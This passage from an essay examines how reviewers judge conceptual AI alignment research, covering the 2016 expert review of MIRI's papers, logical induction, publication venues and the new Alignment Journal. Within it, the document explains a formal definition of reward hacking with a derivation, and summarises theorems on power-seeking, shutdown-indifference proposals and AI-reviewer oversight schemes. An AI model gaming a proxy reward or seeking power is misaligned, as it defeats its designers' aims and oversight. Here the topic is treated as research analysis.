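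ACL 2023, an NLP conference, kept theory and position papers in its ordinary tracks but tried to find them sympathetic reviewers. Its *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* listed theory among the contributions it welcomed. Authors selected their type of contribution from eleven options, which included theory and position papers. The organizers then looked for reviewers who had said they were willing to review that type, partly to avoid reviewers who expect experimental results in a position paper. About 85% of reviews were matched this way. Authors complained that a review didn't fit the type of contribution in 1.2% of cases, but without a figure for earlier years it is hard to say whether the matching helped.

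A separate track for position papers would keep a clarification from competing with experiments, but the clarification could still look obvious. It may also fit the track poorly, because a position paper needs a position that somebody might reject, and few readers may want to argue against a good distinction once they understand it. An author could avoid this problem by arguing that the field has been confusing two things.

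### When a language model writes the review

ARR forbids reviewers to let AI write their reviews, but its area-chair guidelines mention "quite a few reports" of reviewers doing so. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of the text in ICLR's 2024 reviews. If models use shortcuts in reviewing, whether or not human reviewers use the same ones, conceptual papers will increasingly be exposed to them.

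LazyReview tested whether models can recognize the shortcuts in human-written reviews. Small open models did poorly at first. After training on the labelled passages, the best of them named the right shortcut 59% of the time, and another distinguished lazy from acceptable passages 91% of the time. These models are now far behind the best ones, and spotting a lazy passage differs from judging a new idea, so the results don't show whether an AI reviewer would rate a simple idea too high or too low.

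Language models used as reviewers may show a kind of hindsight. Many authors post a paper online months before a conference reviews it, so the training data of a model trained in the meantime may include the idea and discussions of it. The model might then underrate the idea's novelty, much as people in Kelley and Jacoby's experiment underrated an anagram's difficulty because they had recently read the solution. Unlike a person's reading, a model's training data can be cut off at a known date, so researchers could test for this by giving the same paper to a version trained before the idea appeared and another trained after it, and comparing how novel each rated it.

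## What happened when experts reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016

Before Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote down how they expected reviewers to react, which authors rarely do. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) reproduces nine of the reviews in full, whereas conferences usually keep at least part of the reviewing secret. Soares later replied to the reviewers point by point. The reviewed papers belong to agent foundations, the kind of work that Soares and Yudkowsky think reviewers will find too obvious.

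### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found its research hard to judge. It chose five results from a list of results MIRI rated highly. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The other, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", described software that lets a proof-checking system reason about proofs made in a nearly identical system. Open Philanthropy favoured work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add.

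Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, reviewed the written papers, with two advisers on each paper. Eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science, also reviewed the written papers. Logical induction was not yet written up, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

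The advisers mainly assessed whether each paper tackled a real obstacle to safe AI and how much progress it made. The outside reviewers applied more ordinary academic criteria, including difficulty. Open Philanthropy asked them how long somebody else would need to produce similar results, which directly required them to judge in hindsight.

### Forecasting programs that take too long to run

The paper reviewers liked least was "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning", by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether each computer program in a long series will output 0 or 1. Some programs take years to finish, so the answers arrive late, and the delays grow without limit. The forecaster can listen to several experts, each a rule for making predictions, and wants to eventually do as well as the best of them.

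The natural method of trusting the experts with the best records can fail when answers are delayed. Suppose the programs come in blocks, each much longer than all the earlier blocks together. One toss of a fair coin decides the output of every program in a block, and no answers arrive until the block is over. One expert always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and a third always gives 1 a probability of 50%. If the penalty for giving 1 a probability of $p$ when the answer is $x$ is $(p-x)^2$, the third expert's penalty is always ¼, while the other two average ½. But after a block of 1s, the expert who always predicts 1 has by far the best record, because that block outweighs everything before it. A forecaster who follows records will then predict 1 throughout the next block, with a 50% chance of being wrong about every program in it.

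Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm compares experts only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next counted prediction. A block therefore counts at most once, however long it is, and the cautious expert scores better. They proved that if one expert makes the best possible predictions from what anyone has observed so far, the algorithm's losses eventually match that expert's.

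"Inductive Coherence", another of the papers, gives a method for making probabilities consistent with logic. For instance, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anybody knows which is false. Soares wrote that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was surprised that the simple method for learning from patterns and the simple method for staying consistent with logic didn't work together. This was the more conceptual finding, and the attempt to combine the two methods led to logical induction.

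### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups of reviewers found the work, on the whole, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also doubted that the research would do much to reduce the risks of AI, especially if deep learning led to very powerful AI within 20 years, though it called this judgement tentative.

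A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI grow as fast as it could, but Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. Its reasons for giving anything included MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, the chance that the reviewers were wrong, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The conceptual contribution it credited was therefore mostly one that MIRI had made years earlier.

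The proof-checking paper was an exception to the verdict. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research.

### What the reviewers objected to

The nine public reviews cover three papers, with three reviews of each. Sorting the objections takes some judgement, but a count of how many reviews made each one looks roughly like this:

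| Objection | Proof-checking | Inductive Coherence | Asymptotic Convergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful relevance or usefulness | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Far too slow, or guarantees only in the very long run | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar framing, or neglect of related work | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Main result easy or obvious | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors or gaps in proofs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing examples | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

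The most common complaint by far was that the work lacked relevance. Advisers doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to future AI systems, which they expected to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. An outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought it was nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power, because the question arises only when computing power is limited. In reply to a similar objection, Soares said that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He argued that existing theories of ideal prediction can't be computed at all, so even an absurdly slow algorithm was progress.

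The complaint about easiness applied to only one paper, and Soares largely accepted it. An outside reviewer wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results of "Asymptotic Convergence" "in a day or two". Soares agreed that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with" and accepted nearly everything else in that review. The other outside reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The proof had taken less than a week, according to Soares's comments under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post. That is between the two estimates, so hindsight doesn't seem to have made the theorem look much easier than it was.

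Soares's better argument, in the same comments, was that the reviewers had judged the difficulty of the wrong step. He said the impressive step was when Garrabrant noticed that existing theories failed in a deep way, identified two abilities that might fix this, and saw that the obvious route to each one blocked the other. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn one of these insights into a theorem. Soares conceded that this was reasonable to assess, since it is much harder to say afterwards how difficult an informal insight was.

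Open Philanthropy had asked for reviews of the papers one at a time, while Soares counted these two as a single result. But the review forms linked to a MIRI blog post that explained the connection, and one adviser discussed it. This adviser thought the conflict between the two ideas was "perhaps more interesting" than the theorem in "Inductive Coherence", but was "still not super optimistic". The adviser also wrote that the paper's value would have to come from conceptual insight, and that it didn't seem like a deep result that "illuminates lots of other things". The adviser was looking for a conceptual contribution and found it weak, but nothing in the review suggests that it looked too obvious.

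### From "not immediately obvious" to "already obvious"

The adviser who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" also took notes while reading it, and these are close to a record of foresight judgement. After the abstract, the adviser wrote that it was "not immediately obvious to me that this result should even be true". In the finished review, the adviser wrote of the results that "at a high level this is already obvious".

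The two remarks are about different things, although together they look like hindsight bias. The note was about a guess at the theorem, in which every answer was an independent draw from one distribution. The later remark was about the real theorem's assumption that an expert who predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Between the two remarks, the adviser read the statement of the theorem and worked out roughly why it should hold before reading the proof, which is a fairly good reason to call the result easy.

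The notes are more revealing about the paper's negative result, that no method can always keep up with the best expert when delays are unlimited. An outside reviewer called this "trivial to see", explaining that if the delays grow exponentially, a forecaster will have seen only about $\log T$ answers after $T$ steps, too few to tell which expert to trust. Before looking at the paper's example, the adviser tried to build a similar one and found that the attempt didn't work. When the answers are independent draws, long delays only slow the forecaster down, because even $\log T$ answers are eventually enough. Besides long delays, the paper's example needs something like the blocks of identical answers.

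The outside reviewer may have taken that part for granted, but the explanation leaves it out. The reviewer also noted that this trivial observation had not appeared in the literature. This is slight evidence for step 2, that the feeling of obviousness overstates how obvious an idea was. But the theorem is minor, and the adviser had been attempting a harder version of it.

### How good the predictions were

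Yudkowsky's prediction that reviewers would think "I could have thought of that" is hard to score, because he made it about techniques that people might one day use in a safe AI, not about these papers. He expected MIRI's current solutions to be worse than those techniques. Where one of the current solutions looked hard, he wrote, MIRI was "flailing around" in a confusing subject. He thought progress at this stage meant getting people to see that a problem was open. His example was Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether someone switches it off. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky thought it was still a lot of progress from joking that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch.

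The reviewers most admired the paper that looked hardest, as he might have expected. But difficulty wasn't the only reason for the praise, since that paper's outside reviewer also credited its "conceptual jump" in connecting this kind of logic to software that updates itself.

Soares gave probabilities for how the outside reviewers would rate each paper. The last column is a plain reading of their reviews, since nobody asked them for a grade:

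| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking | 10% | 65% | 25% | one good |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | two middling |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | two bad |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | not public |

A standard way to score such forecasts is to take the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for the rating that occurred and 0 for the others), square the differences and add them up. Lower scores are better. Soares averages 0.66 over the five public outside reviews, about the same as the 0.67 that someone would get by giving every rating a one-in-three chance. Five reviews is a small sample, and the score depends on how they are read. Counting the harsher review of "Inductive Coherence" as bad raises it to 0.82, while counting the more detailed review of "Asymptotic Convergence" as middling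 lowers it to 0.57.

He was better at predicting what reviewers would say. He expected them to find "Inductive Coherence" correct and fairly well written but to wonder what it was for, and one outside reviewer wrote almost exactly that. He also predicted complaints that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard methods, and the reviews contained two. But he said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that paper's result incorrect, and an outside reviewer found several problems in the main proof and wrote that nobody could establish its validity as it stood. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor added clarifications.

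He weakly predicted that if the advisers thought "Inductive Coherence" made little progress by MIRI's own standards, they would say that the mathematics didn't seem hard or that the solution seemed fairly obvious. Only one adviser's review of the paper is public, and that adviser was unimpressed for other reasons. The prediction would have fitted "Asymptotic Convergence" much better.

### What a weak review could show

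MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not MIRI had made progress. Open Philanthropy reported this warning alongside its verdict and said it had found no compelling alternative to the reviews other than the long conversations it was already having.

If the warning was right, the ratings could hardly distinguish progress from its absence. Soares gave each outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" a 92% chance of not calling it good. Suppose this figure is correct if MIRI had made real progress, and that a paper without progress would never get a good review, which is as unfavourable to MIRI as possible. Somebody who thought progress 50% likely should then, after one weak review, believe in it with probability

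$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.92}{0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.48$$

All four weak outside reviews together, two of each paper, would lower this to about 35% if they were independent, and they weren't entirely.

A rating that MIRI would have received in either case is not evidence that its research was poor or that reviewers undervalued it. The 92% also came from the head of the organization under review, who had good reason to explain bad reviews in advance. Gregory Lewis, a critic who debated Soares under the fundraising post, thought it more likely that MIRI wasn't doing much good research than that experts couldn't understand it. He thought the appeal to misunderstanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before.

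The reviewers' reasons are more informative than their ratings, because a flaw such as a gap in a proof is there regardless of what anyone predicted. Open Philanthropy also noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. He may have understood something the others missed, or people who find such work promising may be more likely to spend years on it.

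### How people received logical induction

MIRI released the full paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), that September. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea as a stock market. Each statement is a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

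This single condition implies many others. For example, some digits of π are so far along that nobody can compute them. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is 7" well away from 10 cents for such digits, a trader could get rich by betting against it repeatedly, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. To find prices that nobody can exploit, the algorithm simulates the traders, combines them into one large firm and looks for prices at which the firm wouldn't trade.

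Yuan (2016) recommended the paper to mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the group blog the n-Category Café, and called the condition "surprisingly useful". In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield doubted that it captured how mathematicians use analogies to decide what to believe, which was what interested him most. MIRI (2016) reported that the paper had also been discussed on Scott Aaronson's blog. Lewis pointed out that the bloggers were already in MIRI's circle, and Yuan had been an unpaid intern there in 2013.

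*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Andrew Critch co-wrote, lists the achievements of logical inductors and two things the theory still lacked: an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and a useful estimate of how much computing a task needs. Critch also co-wrote the original paper on logical inductors, so this is a friendly assessment, but its second criticism resembles what reviewers had said about the earlier papers.

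### Dewey's critique

Dewey published an assessment of MIRI's theoretical work in 2017. He agreed that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he gave MIRI's approach, once mature, about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

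One of his reasons was that he had found no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Soares replied that AI researchers already benefited from basic theory by people like Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, and that a good theory of reasoning about unproved statements could be similarly useful.

Dewey's other evidence was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He thought MIRI's distance from academia and unusual writing style probably weren't enough to explain this. The reviewers had generally summarized the papers accurately, and some had praised the proof-checking paper, so they weren't simply dismissing an outsider.

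He reached the opposite conclusion about MIRI's decision theory. He was fairly sure, mostly from talking to a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, that it was a significant advance. It too had won few advocates in its field, but in this case he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He did not suggest in either case that experts had found the ideas too obvious. He also pointed out that AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, including how to build an AI that lets people correct it. Those topics were also conceptual contributions.

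Poor communication affected Dewey's own investigation. Halfway through, he wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered that many ideas he thought he had conveyed had come across as quite different ones. Soares blamed himself for assuming, like the people tapping out tunes, that his meaning was clear.

### The 2017 grant

Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, close to the rate Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money was conditional on MIRI raising the same amount from other donors.

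The main reason for the increase was one "very positive review" of logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

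Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would not be more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

The 2016 outside reviewers had never seen logical induction, and the new reviewer was judging a much stronger paper than the ones they had read. The new review is therefore weak evidence that experts came round to an idea they had underrated, though MIRI's supporters could read it that way. The paper combined a new definition with a long series of difficult theorems, the combination that Kalai had said makes the best conceptual papers. Open Philanthropy hasn't published the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer admired the definition or the proofs.

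## Where conceptual alignment work is published and how it is received

Most conceptual work in alignment never gets reviews as careful as the ones Open Philanthropy commissioned of MIRI's papers, often because its authors don't submit it to a journal or conference. They post it on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before or instead of publishing them, or on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, a larger site that anyone can join. Readers comment and vote on posts, but no referee has to approve them.

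A 2022 collection of alignment writing gives a rough idea of where alignment work is published. It contained 707 full-length papers from arXiv and 372 from elsewhere, along with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 1,326 from blogs and personal websites. That is about two Alignment Forum posts for every paper, though posts are usually shorter.

The leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 27 of the safety papers were about agent foundations, compared with 657 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. AAAI, another large AI conference, created a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting, according to the call for papers reproduced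 in Language Log's *Alignment*.

Philosophy journals also publish a little of this work. *Philosophical Studies* published Sven Neth's "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed", which argues that even an AI system that is uncertain about what people want might not defer to them. But the philosopher Seth Lazar says that, apart from some work in logic and philosophy of mind, the philosophy of AI has often been on the margins of the discipline. He partly blames the lack of a community, since many philosophers who work on AI have had to work alone. Lazar is the executive editor of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a new annual volume with its own conference, as Weinberg (2026) reported in *New*.

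### How much theoretical work there is

The most detailed recent count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It divides theoretical work into nine agendas. The survey's website gives the number of outputs for each under *Theory*, and the survey itself estimates how many people work on most of them:

| Agenda | Outputs | Full-time researchers |
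|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | 9 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 5–10 |

The outputs total 65, though some may appear under more than one agenda. The staffing estimates total between 14 and 73 people, compared with more than 500 who work on adjusting the behaviour of existing models. Several of the 65 outputs are mainly theorems rather than conceptual clarification. The website lists them all as papers, but some are forum posts, such as "What Is The Alignment Problem?" by the LessWrong user johnswentworth.

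The survey probably undercounts early conceptual work. Its compilers searched arXiv for abstracts and titles containing "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and went through every Alignment Forum post. They gathered more than 2,000 links and included about 700, according to *Methodology*. They say they try to include early-stage ideas but generally fail, and mostly capture "things you can write a paper on already". A researcher still working out what the question is may not have produced anything of that kind.

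Whether conferences under-represent agent foundations relative to the survey depends on how outputs are labelled. Agent foundations accounts for 10 of about 700 outputs in the survey (1.4%) and 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences (1.2%), so by these labels conferences hardly under-represent it. But the conference classification had no separate categories for tiling agents or natural abstractions, so some papers on those topics may have been counted as agent foundations. If all 65 theoretical outputs in the survey were counted that way too, its share there would be about 9%, roughly eight times its share at the conferences. The two sets of figures also cover different periods.

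Even a large gap wouldn't show that reviewers were rejecting conceptual papers, because few people might be submitting them. The 27 accepted papers could have come from about 110 submissions, at a normal acceptance rate of around 25%, or from 270, at a rate of 10%. The lower rate would suggest that reviewers are hard on such work, but calculating the actual rate would require a count of rejected submissions.

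### Why authors may not submit

Alignment researchers have had several reasons to avoid journals and conferences. Forum posts appear immediately, and the people most interested in the topic reply within days. Advocates of an online hub for alignment research said that twenty years earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or journal, but the internet had made a forum the better choice. They wanted to coordinate many researchers with very different approaches and bring in new researchers, and for an author with those aims, a forum post is the final publication.

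Some researchers chose not to publish. In the 2018 update in which Soares complained that AI had no venue for publishing reduced confusion, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that some might help people build dangerous systems. A count of publications would miss the results it kept private, even though no reviewer had rejected them.

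Authors may also avoid submitting their work because they expect a rejection, as Mitzenmacher did with his more conceptual papers in theoretical computer science. They could be wrong about how reviewers would react, but they wouldn't find out without submitting. A survey could ask people who wrote well-regarded forum posts whether they considered submitting them, where, and why they didn't.

Writing for a journal also may not be worth the time. Someone writing a forum post can assume that readers know what "corrigibility" means and why anybody cares, but someone writing a paper for outsiders has to explain this and relate it to earlier academic work. The effort may help someone with a university career get a job. An independent researcher funded by people who read the forum has much less to gain.

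### Four papers that conferences accepted

Conferences have accepted several alignment papers whose value was largely conceptual. ICML accepted Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization in 2022. NeurIPS accepted Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking in 2021 and Joar Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking in 2022. ICLR accepted "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" in 2024.

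The theorems on power-seeking formalized an old argument that agents with very different goals will all want to gain resources and keep their options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor that leads to one room and a hall that leads to three. Each room has a different reward, and the agent can end up in only one. In three quarters of the possible ways to assign the four rewards to the rooms, the best room is off the hall. So for most goals of this kind, the best choice is to keep more options open. Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions of this result.

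"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (NeurIPS 2021) proves that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. A reviewer could easily call this obvious, since the informal argument had been around for years. The proof adds the conditions under which it holds. It applies to agents that choose optimally, and "most" means most of the ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes. Designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random, so a reviewer could accept the theorem and still doubt that it describes the systems people will build. That would be a more useful criticism than saying the result was already known.

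The paper on reward hacking is an even better example of a definition that makes its main result look easy. People had used the term for cases like the boat-racing game, in which an agent does well by the reward its designers wrote down and badly by what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a way of behaving $\pi$ earns on average under the true objective, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be what it earns under the designers' substitute, or proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

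$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi)$$

In words, an agent can improve its score on the proxy while doing worse at what the designers want.

To see when this can happen, describe each way of behaving by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The reward it earns is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each objective has a direction in which its reward increases fastest. Call these directions $u$ for the true objective and $v$ for the proxy, both of length 1. Now start from an agent that sometimes tries everything, so that its behaviour can shift a little in any possible direction, and move it in the direction $v-u$. The proxy reward changes in proportion to

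$$v\cdot(v-u) = 1 - u\cdot v$$

and the true reward in proportion to

$$u\cdot(v-u) = u\cdot v - 1$$

If $u$ and $v$ differ, $u\cdot v$ is less than 1, so the proxy reward goes up and the true reward goes down. Therefore, if an agent may behave in any way, including at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective is constant.

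Once hacking is defined, Skalse and colleagues need only a few lines to show that a nearly correct proxy can still be hacked. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that reviewers give too little credit for asking the question in cases like this. But the conclusion matters to anyone who hoped that such a proxy would be safe. Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful proxies that can't be hacked do exist if the agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from. A reviewer might fairly object that the definition treats a tiny loss and a catastrophe alike, so designers can't use it to identify which proxies are dangerous enough to worry about.

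Three of the four papers came with theorems or experiments, which fits Kalai's view that the best conceptual papers usually have strong technical content. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" consists mostly of argument, so a leading conference can accept a paper without much of either. But four well-known successes can't show what share of such papers conferences accept, because comparable papers that failed are much harder to find. An accepted paper may also have had a reviewer who found its main idea obvious and was outvoted.

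### Votes, borrowed terms and missing citations

Some conceptual work gets generous credit outside the conferences. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which explained why current models' good behaviour hadn't removed his worries about future ones. The essay had 416 points and 100 comments on LessWrong, and the site's moderators featured it. Hubinger was the first author of the paper that introduced "inner alignment", and his reputation probably attracted some of the votes. Voters can also see the current score, and they may be rewarding a conclusion they share. A single popular essay can't show how readers treat conceptual posts in general.

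The spread of terms is better evidence, because people use a term when they need it. LessWrong has a page titled *Outer Alignment*, which describes the problem as "intuitive enough to understand" but extremely difficult to solve in practice. Arb Research lists "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution" among the standard problems that five of its nine theoretical agendas are meant to address. It also describes one approach as assuming "no mesaoptimisers", without explaining the word. Hardly any reader would have understood either phrase a few years earlier.

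Success of this kind can make a paper's citation count understate its influence. The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source. Few biologists, for example, cite Darwin when they mention natural selection. The effect should be strong for definitions and distinctions, because people can use them without repeating anything the original paper did, whereas someone who borrows a dataset has to say where it came from.

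Suppose that three years after a paper introduces a distinction, 50 new papers use it and 80% of them cite the original, so the original gets 40 citations that year. Five years later, 400 new papers use the distinction, but it is common knowledge and only 10% cite the original. The original gets 40 citations again, although eight times as many papers use the distinction. Anyone judging by citations would conclude that interest had stopped growing.

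An idea can also be undervalued when people use it without citing its source. Reviewers don't cause this, but it resembles hindsight obviousness, since people stop citing an idea partly because it no longer seems to be anyone's in particular. The same thing happens to methods, so it doesn't necessarily put conceptual work at a disadvantage. Authors also cite famous papers for their labels without using their arguments, which has the opposite effect. To compare the two effects, somebody could search for papers that use terms like "inner alignment" and count how many of those that rely on the distinction cite Hubinger and colleagues.

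Authors also need credit that employers and funders recognize. A hiring committee in a computer science department may give no weight to forum votes, while a funder who reads the forum may give them a lot. A conceptual distinction can therefore make its author well known among alignment researchers but do little for the author's academic career. Whether such work gets too little credit depends partly on which of these groups one considers.

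### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026, is an attempt to connect these two kinds of credit. In a post about its planned features, the journal criticized the existing venues. Traditional journals are slow and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term gains in capability and too little on long-term understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't provide formal publications that help a career. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get deep expert review, and reviewers get no academic credit for it.

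None of these complaints is that reviewers find clarifications obvious. The closest, about conferences, concerns what reviewers value rather than how surprised they are. The organizers offered their experience rather than acceptance rates as evidence, and they have an obvious interest in there being a gap. They chose a journal over a conference mainly to publish continuously and to draw on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, instead of relying on whoever had submitted papers that year.

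In the first announcement, the organizers said that the journal would initially favor foundational work, because many people had said conferences served it badly. It would judge papers on whether they were theoretically sound and deepened people's understanding. One reader asked about very speculative philosophy, including work whose author isn't yet clear about the subject, and argued that most of the key questions in alignment are of this kind. The organizers replied that publishing work with less objective standards is risky for a new journal in a technical field, since seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. But they also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for a list of model papers. The reader suggested an early paper by Yudkowsky on decision theory, a forerunner of the paper Schwarz refereed.

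One reader objected to the journal's name because much of the work within its scope isn't about giving AI systems human values, and said "theoretical AI safety" would describe it better. Another thought the announcement, with its talk of "key bets" and "status-chasing", was written for LessWrong and might make academics feel it wasn't addressed to them. That is a danger for a journal that hopes to give forum ideas academic standing. The organizers also warned that the journal could become a bottleneck for people seeking status.

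The Alignment Journal has since defined its scope more precisely. It seeks claims whose importance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Its examples include theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It also welcomes impossibility results, refutations and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Favoured topics include agent foundations, decision theory and moral philosophy. Editors will decline without review any position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and any paper that reports benchmarks without a theoretical advance.

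The journal could therefore accept a conceptual paper without a theorem or an experiment. The requirement that an argument could be wrong should exclude most relabelling, because a new name is not a claim. It might also make a pure distinction harder to publish, since nobody can refute a distinction the way they can refute a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues would probably have met the requirement, since they made claims about when training would produce systems with objectives of their own. The journal also doesn't require strict novelty, and will accept a synthesis of existing ideas if it is insightful enough. This could help an author whose referee says that the idea was already circulating.

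MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit to the journal. Its eight senior editors include Lazar and Vanessa Kosoy, whose "Optimal Predictors" was one of the papers in the 2016 review of MIRI. Aaronson and Christiano are among its seven advisers. The journal has a year's funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and additional support from other donors.

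At one point the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review, all fairly technical. One gave conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is aligned. Another modelled when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to disaster, and a third extended a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. The last was a critical survey of more than twenty methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Only two of the four had any reviewers yet. Three of them centre on theorems, so they won't show how the journal handles a paper whose main contribution is a distinction. Perhaps people who write such papers are waiting to see what the journal accepts, or still prefer the forum.

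### Judging conceptual research done by AI

Assessing conceptual work becomes more urgent if AI systems produce large amounts of it. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates conceptual alignment research from running experiments and from making particular systems safer. He expects experiments to be easier to automate because they require much the same abilities as improving AI in general, and conceptual research to be harder because nothing reliably indicates what counts as progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it as part of experimental work. He thinks it is often the hardest part of that work.

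He considers the potential benefit large, since a system that did conceptual research well could work out most of what else was needed. He suggests training models on selected examples, finding ways to extract more information from existing conceptual research, and building benchmarks for this ability. But somebody has to choose the examples and grade the answers. If graders mark clarifications down for seeming obvious, the trained system will learn to avoid them, and may produce elaborate ideas instead of useful ones.

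How well such grading could work depends on how far experts agree. Cotton-Barratt gives no figures for this. The NeurIPS analysis found that about half of the variation in scores reflected something that a paper's reviewers shared, but that figure covers papers of every kind. If $\rho$ is the shared fraction for one grader, then for the average of $k$ graders it is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

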